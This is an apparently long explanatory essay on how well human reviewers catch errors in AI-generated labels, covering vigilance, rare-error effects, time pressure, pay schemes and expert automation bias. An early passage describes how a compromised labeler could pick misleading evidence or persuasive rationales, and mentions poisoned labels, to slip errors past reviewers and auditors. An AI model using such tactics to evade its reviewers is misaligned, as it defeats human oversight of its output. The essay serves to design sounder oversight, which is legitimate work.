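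In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at Google DeepMind on harder items. They built an AI system to check sentences from Gemini's answers, and gave people the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. The system was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. People relied on the system too much when they saw its explanation, label and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

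Jain and colleagues had people judge the 280 sentences with this evidence and kept the system's own verdicts on the rest. Accuracy over the full set of 1,918 was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people were unaided and 87.7% for the system alone. As people gained practice, however, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

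Nobody had compromised the system that chose those quotations. An attacker who controls the labeler could make it choose misleading ones, so the evidence should come from a separate search. The developer can still keep the rationales for someone else to read after the reviewers have answered, because Ge and colleagues found that a crude attack may show up in them.

A labeler's arguments can also mislead an auditor about how many errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers flag 30 labels that turn out to be wrong. To estimate how many others they missed, the auditor has mixed in labels known to be wrong, without any arguments for them. Reviewers catch 70% of these planted errors, which implies that there were about 43 real errors (30 ÷ 0.70) and that reviewers missed 13. But the real errors came with arguments. If reviewers catch only 45% of such errors, there were about 67 (30 ÷ 0.45), and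 they missed 37.

Planting more errors of the same kind would make the 70% more precise but would not make it apply to the real errors. The auditor could write equally persuasive rationales for the planted errors, but would have to guess how persuasive the attacker's are. If the auditor hides every rationale instead, no guess is needed, because reviewers see real and planted errors in the same form. Even then, the 70% applies only if the planted errors are as hard to recognize as the ones the attacker chose.

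## Do reviewers stop catching errors when the labeler is almost always right?

A labeler that is wrong on 1% of items produces better data than one that is wrong on 10%, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors. Researchers have studied three processes that could cause this. In vigilance decline, people detect less the longer they work on a task. In complacency, they check a machine less because it has been reliable. In the prevalence effect, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

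These processes would look different in a reviewer's work. A reviewer whose vigilance declines catches fewer errors at eleven o'clock than at nine, and recovers after a break. A complacent reviewer looks up fewer dates in the sixth week than in the first, at any hour. The prevalence effect can cause even a rested reviewer who reads every item to miss errors, because someone who expects a label to be right needs stronger evidence before calling it wrong.

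### Time on task

During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for submarines missed more signals as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built the "Clock Test", which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later studies, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

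In the clock test, a skipped step is over in a moment, whereas a label stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and X-ray screening. A reviewer who notices a lapse in attention can reread the item, so the decline may be smaller in label review than in the clock test.

### Constant and changing reliability

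*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system detected a consistently low or consistently high share of malfunctions for some people, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

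After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference.

The study compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not show that people check a more reliable machine less. The result is partly reassuring about reviewers who only check labels, because the people who became complacent also had to steer an aircraft. Reviewers who also write labels or answer messages are in a situation closer to theirs. Beck and colleagues' short experiment found no effect of early errors, which doesn't contradict this result.

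### Rare errors and the reviewer's threshold

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found that radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

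Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Suppose we use a number to represent how wrong each label looks to the reviewer. Correct labels average 0 and wrong labels average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 2. The two groups overlap, so some correct labels look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags every label above it.

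An ideal observer picks the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes. If a missed error and a false flag cost the same, *d* is the sensitivity and *p* is the share of labels that are wrong, then

criterion = *d* ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ *d*.

When half the labels are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the criterion lies midway between the two averages. As errors become rarer, the criterion moves up. The table shows the result for a sensitivity of 2.

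| Share of labels that are wrong | Criterion | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The observer is equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones in all three rows, and is neither tired nor lazy. In a batch of 1,000 labels with ten errors, an observer who kept the criterion at 1.0 would catch about eight of the errors but would also flag about 157 correct labels, so an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible accepts nearly everything.

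The result depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag. If a miss is ten times as bad, the ideal observer catches 44% of errors instead of 10% when 1% of labels are wrong. Auditors usually have good reason to treat misses as worse, particularly if someone else examines every flag before changing a label. But reviewers may not know this unless the auditor tells them.

People shift their criterion less than an ideal observer would. When half the images had a target, Wolfe's searchers missed 7% of targets. If their false alarm rate was also 7%, their sensitivity was about 3. An ideal observer with that sensitivity would miss about 53% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, while the searchers missed 30%. The comparison is rough, because the searchers may not have started from a neutral criterion, but it suggests that real reviewers catch more rare errors and raise more false flags than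 the table implies.

Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in a batch where one label in a hundred is wrong than in experiments such as Beck's and Palod's, where half or more of the answers were wrong, even if the tasks were otherwise the same.

A better labeler still leaves fewer errors after review. In a batch of 10,000 labels, the ideal observer in the table would miss about 540 errors if 10% of labels were wrong and about 90 if 1% were. But the review becomes much less informative. An auditor who used the share of flagged labels as the error rate would report 6.2% when the true rate is 10%, and 0.15% when it is 1%.

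Growth in the number of items can also cancel the improvement. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also notes that people need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI improves.

### Is the criterion really what changes?

The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one (a standardized difference of 1.80). Their sensitivity hardly changed (a difference of 0.13, not significant). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be below 1.80. The meta-analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons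 because they lacked the necessary data.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to people's thoughts drifting from the task. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays.

The two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 84% and a false-flag rate of 16% daydreams through half the items and accepts all of those. The rates fall to 42% and 8%. An analyst using signal detection theory would conclude that the reviewer had become less willing to flag labels and that sensitivity had dropped from 2 to 1.2, although neither had changed on the items the reviewer read. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, makes a similar point about long periods of monitoring, where researchers still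 disagree about whether sensitivity falls at all. If mind wandering caused most misses, Caruso and colleagues would probably have found a clearer drop in measured sensitivity, but mind wandering may still explain many misses in a dull task.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get into the habit of giving the common response, and then give it too soon. A reviewer who has clicked "accept" 200 times could likewise click it again before checking the label properly. A button for undoing the last decision would be a simple precaution.

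The shift in criterion was larger when people were told after each decision whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback teaches people how rare the targets are, because it usually confirms that there was nothing to find. In experiments on matching faces and spotting road hazards, the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Label reviewers seldom learn whether their decisions were right, so the laboratory figures may overstate how many errors they miss.

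Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes change in the opposite direction. When one category becomes rare, they begin to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. A reviewer who no longer sees false dates might start flagging awkward sentences, so the flag rate would stay level as the labels improved. Caruso and colleagues point out that this effect has not reliably appeared in visual search, but judging a label is perhaps closer to sorting than to searching.

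Some kinds of error can be very rare even in a batch with many errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a mobile game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted items that appeared in more than 1% of bags 92% of the time, but spotted the 30 items that appeared in less than 0.15% of bags only 27% of the time. The game was not a controlled experiment, so the rare items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, if reviewers behave in the same way, an auditor cannot apply an overall catch rate to an unusual kind of mistake, such as a poisoned label that favours one company.

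### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of an AI aid. He hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested mathematics, so he could score each decision. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew its accuracy and practised with it on eight applicants, with feedback, before the 32 decisions that counted.

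The table shows approximate results, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per applicant | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each applicant with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI. But recruiters with no AI took about as long as those with the 85% AI, so the difference could equally mean that the weaker AI made people work harder. The number of sections they opened in each application did not differ significantly.

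Dell'Acqua models this as a choice about effort. A recruiter studies an application only if the AI leaves enough doubt to make the work worthwhile, and a more precise AI leaves less doubt. The model assumes that anyone who studies the application gets the answer right. Combined accuracy is then lowest with an AI of middling precision, because it is good enough to discourage checking but still makes mistakes.

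The experiment supports this prediction only weakly. The 75% and 85% groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = .52). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = .06, or .05 with further controls). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

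The paper does not report what share of the AI's errors recruiters caught, but it can be calculated from the same table. A decision was correct when the recruiter followed a right recommendation or rejected a wrong one. The recommendations recruiters followed were those same right ones plus the wrong ones they missed. Subtracting the rate of followed recommendations from the rate of correct decisions therefore gives caught errors minus missed errors, and the two add up to the AI's error rate. With the unrounded figures, recruiters caught about 52% of the errors made by the 85% accurate AI (8 of every 15) and about 95% of those made by the 75% accurate AI (24 of every 25).

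Trust is probably not the only cause of this large gap. Recruiters without AI judged only 72% of applicants correctly, so those who caught 95% of the weaker AI's errors must have found many of them easy to see. The better AI presumably made its mistakes on harder cases. Recruiters with the weaker AI also rejected about 31% of its correct recommendations, compared with 22% for recruiters with the better AI, which is why their overall accuracy was hardly higher.

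Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters had little to contribute. The 85% AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, while recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. Collins expects the differences in time and effort to be more likely to replicate than the difference in accuracy.

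Dell'Acqua suggests that a firm may sometimes get better decisions from people by giving them a lower-quality AI. For label review, this would be a poor choice. A developer who replaced an 85% accurate labeler with a 75% accurate one would start with ten more wrong labels in every hundred, and in this experiment the recruiters' extra effort would have brought the final labels to only about 75% accuracy.

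*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a more recent test, used a Claude model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts of company figures such as revenue and net income, and could look up one line of the original statement at a time. When it knew the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common, though not in the pattern the paper predicted. The paper cautions that this result is not direct evidence about people. The result does suggest that replacing a human reviewer with a model would not automatically remove the problem.

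### Do long experiments create the problem?

Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suggest that experiments on AI advice may exaggerate how readily people accept errors. Many give people 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row. Participants may get tired, whereas a doctor who consults an AI about a few patients a day might stay alert.

In a test of this, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction on the screen. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, in random order, and every block contained exactly one wrong prediction. Some participants did all the blocks in one sitting, while others did one block at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between blocks.

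In the single session, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The time people spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Growing trust, boredom or fatigue could explain the trend, but rarer errors and harder items cannot, because the error rate never changed and the order was random.

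Short sessions did not clearly help. Acceptance of wrong predictions also rose among people who worked in short sessions and saw explanations, and fell slightly among those who saw none. In the analysis by block, people in short sessions accepted more wrong predictions overall, but the difference was not significant when individuals were compared. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so ten short ones may have been as tiresome as one long one. The experiment had 47 people in four groups, so it does not settle Zhang and colleagues' question.

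If long runs of tasks make people accept more errors, experiments overstate how often a doctor with only a few cases would accept them. But many label reviewers do work through long runs of similar items, which may be longer than the 50 in the single session. The upward trend in that session would then be a warning about their ordinary work.

### Breaks, bursts of errors and harder items

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for vigilance decline. In Mackworth's experiments, half an hour's rest after the first half hour restored performance completely. Shorter pauses may be enough. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Telling people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's work. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably limit sessions to about half an hour, although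 the experiments involved watching for brief signals, not reading labels.

Feedback reduced or removed the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, but in visual search it made people more reluctant to report rare targets. A reviewer who hears after every label that accepting it was correct may stay alert and still miss more errors. By contrast, in an experiment on mammograms that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of missed targets after each block made people too ready to report one. A developer who did this would have to deceive the reviewers, who would then flag more correct labels as errors.

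Letting people see more errors seems to help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven changes to a search for rare targets. Slowing people down did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The only change that worked was inserting short bursts with common targets and feedback between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if the bursts made them more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other things. *Vigilance and Target Detection* similarly reports that people who first practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare.

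The extra false alarms may be acceptable. If 1% of labels are wrong, and bursts of errors lead the reviewer in the earlier table to use the criterion that suits a 10% error rate, the reviewer would catch between four and five of the ten errors in 1,000 labels, instead of one, and would raise about 18 false flags. Someone would then have to examine about 22 flagged labels to find those four or five errors. A false alarm in label review often takes only a few minutes to resolve, whereas one in cancer screening frightens a patient and leads to more tests.

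Inserting known targets among the ordinary items has produced less consistent results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents the method as a way to reduce misses, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain as much from a second reviewer as from inserted targets, provided the two reviewers do not miss the same errors.

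Adding harder items might keep reviewers alert even if those items contain no errors. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues later found that extra mental demands helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which performance was worse and again declined over time. Adding a few demanding items to a dull queue seems worth trying, but a queue of only hard cases could tire reviewers faster than an easy one.

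## What do time limits, quotas and pay do to reviewing?

Even a rested reviewer who expects to find errors may earn less by looking for them. Suppose a developer pays $0.10 for each reviewed item, whether the reviewer approves the label or corrects it. A reviewer who approves every label after 10 seconds earns $36 an hour, while one who spends 60 seconds checking each label earns $6.

Most people would presumably check some items and approve the rest quickly. To earn $10 an hour, a reviewer has to finish 100 items, which leaves time to check 52 of them and approve the other 48 after 10 seconds each.

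| Items per hour | Hourly pay | Share of labels the reviewer has time to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | $6 | 100% |
| 100 | $10 | 52% |
| 150 | $15 | 28% |
| 200 | $20 | 16% |
| 360 | $36 | 0% |

If a reviewer picks labels to check at random and finds 90% of the errors in those labels, they will catch about 25% of all errors at 150 items an hour. Reviewers who can tell which labels look doubtful will do better. Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed, but a quota of 150 items an hour limits checking just as much.

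### Does more time help people reject wrong labels?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 crowdworkers predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, then reversed eight of its correct predictions to test whether participants would notice. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so extra time increased disagreement only with the reversed predictions.

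Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from 15 more seconds is 1.5 to 27 points.

In a follow-up with 479 people, extra time helped much less. The researchers gave participants three useful facts about each student that the AI did not have. Where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working without it were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw its prediction were right 36.4% of the time with about 18 seconds and 37.5% with 25 seconds, a gain of 1.1 points where the earlier result suggested 7 or 8. Accuracy rose to 43.8% only when people with 25 seconds also learned that the AI's confidence was low, and that information may have helped more than the extra time.

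Many people in the unaided group found the right answer in the same 25 seconds, but those who saw the AI's prediction scored 24 points lower. A developer therefore can't assume that relaxing a tight deadline will make reviewers judge independently of the label.

A reviewer can usually check a label against the item or a rulebook, which isn't possible when predicting whether a student will pass. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used a task that is closer to label review in this respect. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%.

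In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw one countdown for the whole session and another for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. If people exceeded the 60 seconds, the second clock turned red and ran into negative numbers, but nothing else happened. The table shows averages without and with the clocks. Choosing an inferior medicine counted as half right.

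| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Inferior or wrong advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 86 → 44 | .66 → .51 | – |
| AI's advice shown first | 76 → 41 | .77 → .74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 → 55 | .79 → .76 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice from the start, time pressure nearly doubled their output and lowered their accuracy by only three points. But they now accepted 59% of the poor recommendations, which a manager who tracked only output and accuracy would miss. They had good reason to rely on the AI, because people without it did far worse under time pressure. But a developer who wants to know how often the AI is wrong would learn much less from their answers. People who answered before seeing the advice accepted fewer poor recommendations under time pressure, and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

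In the other experiment, with 159 people, the increase in accepted errors was not significant (51% without clocks and 56% with them). Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks, and people who had worked with a clock stayed fast after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, habits formed during a rushed project could carry over to the next one.

The effect of a deadline may also depend on which part of the work it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. People usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise, but cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance.

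### Penalties and bonuses

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used the task closest to ordinary labeling, asking 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI label that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. They earned $0.50 for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one, and in another they earned the $0.50 only if they answered within 30 seconds.

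The first version of the paper found that higher stakes improved people's use of AI advice, but the revised 2025 version reports mixed effects. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's label, but accuracy hardly changed. People who started with the right answer were somewhat less likely to keep it when the AI contradicted them, unless the tool highlighted the words it based its label on.

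More effort probably would not help much here, because people can tell these fake reviews from real ones only 55% of the time. The same may be true of the accounting rules in Beck's experiment, where a bonus had no clear effect. Paying for accuracy makes more sense when a reviewer can look something up, as in the Suez Canal example.

The 30-second limit had a more consistent effect, and it was harmful. Participants rushed more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds on average, and their accuracy fell slightly. Haduong and Smith suggest that people coped by following the AI, and one participant described doing so. This would explain why people gave up more correct answers, but not why they adopted fewer of the AI's correct labels when their own first answer was wrong. Perhaps some had no time to reconsider.

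Another approach is to pay people for working out the answer themselves. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), the argument for this begins with a simple model. A person who accepts the AI's answer saves the effort of solving the problem. If that effort is worth λ, a correct answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β, a rational person accepts whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ ÷ (γ + β).

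Suppose a reviewer values the effort of solving an item at $0.05, a correct answer earns $0.10, and a wrong one carries no penalty. Solving the item is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. A reviewer who would be right 95% of the time alone should therefore accept any label that is at least 45% likely to be right. With two possible labels, nearly every label from a reasonably accurate labeler meets that threshold.

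Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and either accepted it or opened an answer screen to choose their own. One group earned £0.06 per correct answer. A second group earned £0.03, plus another £0.03 if they had opened the answer screen. A third group earned £0.03, plus £0.06 for using the answer screen on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

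Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer directly. By the paper's weighted averages, they did so on 51% of photographs without a bonus, 13% with the general bonus and 20% with the targeted one. But people with the general bonus opened the answer screen and then entered the AI's answer anyway 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of them may have agreed with the AI, while others wrote that they had done it for the money.

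Accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The paper reports these differences as highly significant, but it puts their standardized sizes at about 0.1, and with 60 people per group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The bonus clearly increased visits to the answer screen, but it is much less clear that it improved the answers. A developer who pays extra for "independent" labels while the machine's label is visible could end up paying for copies of the machine's label.

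### The contracting paradox

Paying for accuracy becomes harder as the labeler improves. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $0.05 in time and effort and always reveals an error, and a share *p* of the labels is wrong. For the check to be worthwhile, the bonus for each caught error has to exceed

$0.05 ÷ *p*.

The bonus has to be $0.50 if 10% of labels are wrong, $5 if 1% are wrong and $50 if 0.1% are wrong. If a check costs $0.50 in lost approvals, as in the example at the start of this section, each bonus has to be ten times as large.

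These bonuses are large, but the developer rarely pays them. At an error rate of 0.1%, one $50 bonus per 1,000 labels costs $0.05 per label. Paying for every correct final label costs far more. A reviewer who approves everything is already right 99.9% of the time, so checking raises the chance of being paid by only 0.1 percentage points. The payment per correct label then has to exceed $50 to make checking worthwhile, and the developer owes it on all 1,000 labels, which comes to more than $50,000 to find one error.

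Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, analyzed this problem in 2025 and called it the human–AI contracting paradox. Their model also covers whether the firm uses a human check at all. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm might avoid paying for a human check even when it would give the best results. The firm could instead limit its use of AI, drop the check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

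Firms can pay reviewers less if the AI's weaknesses are predictable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and nine of those errors are among 100 labels of a recognizable kind, such as legal questions. The error rate in that group is 9%, so a payment of $0.56 per correct label is enough, compared with $5 per correct label across the whole batch. The payment can also be lower if checks take less effort. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier.

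In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the result to any payment that depends only on whether the final labels are correct, including flat rates per correct label, random spot checks and complicated bonus schemes. They prove that if the developer cannot fine the reviewer, the payment needed to maintain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

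Some schemes are still far cheaper than others. Suppose the reviewer gets a single payment if a batch of 1,000 labels contains no errors after review. If 0.1% of labels are wrong before review, a reviewer who approves everything will be paid 37% of the time, so the payment must be about $80 to make $50 worth of checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.01%, it must be about $525. But to know whether to pay, the developer would need the correct labels for all 1,000 items, which would make the reviewer largely unnecessary.

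Yin and colleagues propose adding a small share of planted errors and paying a bonus for each one that the reviewer corrects. Let ρ be the share of planted errors, *b* the value of the bonus to the reviewer, *q*(*e*) the chance that effort *e* reveals an error, and *c*(*e*) the cost of that effort. The reviewer then chooses the effort at which

ρ × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

where the marks denote rates of change. The labeler's own error rate does not appear in the equation. In the simpler example, if 5% of labels are planted errors, a bonus of just over $1 makes a $0.05 check worthwhile, however good the labeler is.

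Yin and colleagues' model leaves out false flags because it assumes reviewers change a label only when it is wrong. If there are only two possible labels, a real reviewer could collect every bonus by reversing every label, so the developer would also have to penalize changes to labels known to be right. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on existing survey and protein data, using assumed formulas for how people respond to pay. The tests therefore do not show what real reviewers would do.

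Some evidence suggests that people save effort where the machine seems reliable. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants tried less hard when the AI was confident. But participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, so they were not simply copying it to save time.

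The calculations above also assume that reviewers know how often the labeler is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. A reviewer on a tight quota who stops checking also stops finding errors, and may take this as a sign that there are few.

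Small differences between reviewers can have large effects in such models. If a check is worth $0.06 to a reviewer, they should check everything if each check costs them $0.05 and nothing if it costs them $0.07. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, find similar sudden switches in a more general model, where tiny differences in people's ability to verify lead to sharply different behaviour. A modest cut to each bonus could therefore stop some reviewers from checking altogether.

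### Scores for agreement

Developers and labeling companies also need a way to decide whose work to accept. According to Yin and colleagues, labeling systems often include items with known answers and use them to screen workers, weight their labels, or decide on bonuses and penalties. Some researchers also screen workers by their past approval rates. Rastogi and colleagues admitted only crowdworkers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 98% of their work approved, and Haduong and Smith required 95% approval. Under the 98% rule, a worker with 100 tasks loses access after the third rejection.

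Not all annotators are paid per item. Haduong and Smith list several language datasets whose creators paid annotators by the hour. None of these papers measures how many reviewers of machine labels work under timers, quotas or agreement scores, so although the incentives are easy to work out, the harm such scores do in practice is inferred rather than measured.

The worst case is scoring reviewers on how often they agree with the machine. Suppose the labeler is right 95% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and wrongly flags 2% of its correct labels will agree with it on 94.1% of items. A reviewer with the same false-flag rate who catches only 40% of the errors will agree on 96.1%, and one who approves everything will agree on 100%. A company that dismisses anyone below 95% will dismiss the careful reviewer and keep the other two.

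A company might instead score reviewers by how often they agree with each other. This works well for obvious errors, which most colleagues will also flag. But in Beck's experiment, reviewers caught only 31% of the figures that broke an accounting rule. A reviewer who flagged such a figure would disagree with a randomly chosen colleague 69% of the time, and could raise their score by approving a figure they knew to be wrong. In general, flagging a wrong label improves a reviewer's score only if a colleague who sees the same label is more likely than not to flag it too.

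All of this can happen without reviewers planning it. Someone who loses points for several correct flags on difficult items may conclude that they misunderstood the rule. If the colleagues label the items without seeing the machine's answer, it can't sway them all toward the same label, but a reviewer who is right about something most people get wrong will still lose points. For difficult items, a fairer score would compare each reviewer's labels with answers that careful people had worked out beforehand without seeing the machine's label.

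## Are experts less inclined to accept wrong machine judgments?

Developers who hire doctors or teachers to check labels hope they will catch errors crowdworkers miss. Experts are more likely to recognize a wrong label and, separately, may be more willing to overrule the machine. In the copying model, a reviewer catches a wrong label only by judging it independently and correctly. An expert who is right 95% of the time when judging independently but copies half the labels catches 47.5% of errors, while a less skilled reviewer who is right 75% of the time but copies a fifth of the labels catches 60%.

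### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide a patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

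| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy was within three points of each other. A developer who compared such reviewers on the output of a good labeler would therefore see almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group chose the right category more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still less than half the time. The five people in the very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

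The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right half the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by only about 30 points, and right suggestions account for the rest of the gap. The last column also understates how often radiologists caught wrong suggestions, since a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still pick another wrong category.

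Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that it made mistakes far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It is unclear whether the design exaggerates the bias, because ten correct suggestions in a row would encourage trust, but the 30% error rate afterwards gave the radiologists more reason for doubt than they would have in a clinic.

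### Experiments with an unaided comparison

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the tool had marked something harmless.

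Without the tool, the three least experienced readers rated these harmless spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 cases, as did the three most experienced. When the tool showed a false alarm, the least experienced readers gave that rating in only 7 of 30 cases, while the most experienced still gave it in 19. Since the two groups were equally sure without the tool, the difference came from how they responded to the alarm.

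The inexperienced readers had good reason to take the tool's alarms seriously, because they found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the tool. The most experienced readers found 94% alone, so they had little to gain. With three readers in each group, one unusually stubborn or compliant reader could change these results a great deal.

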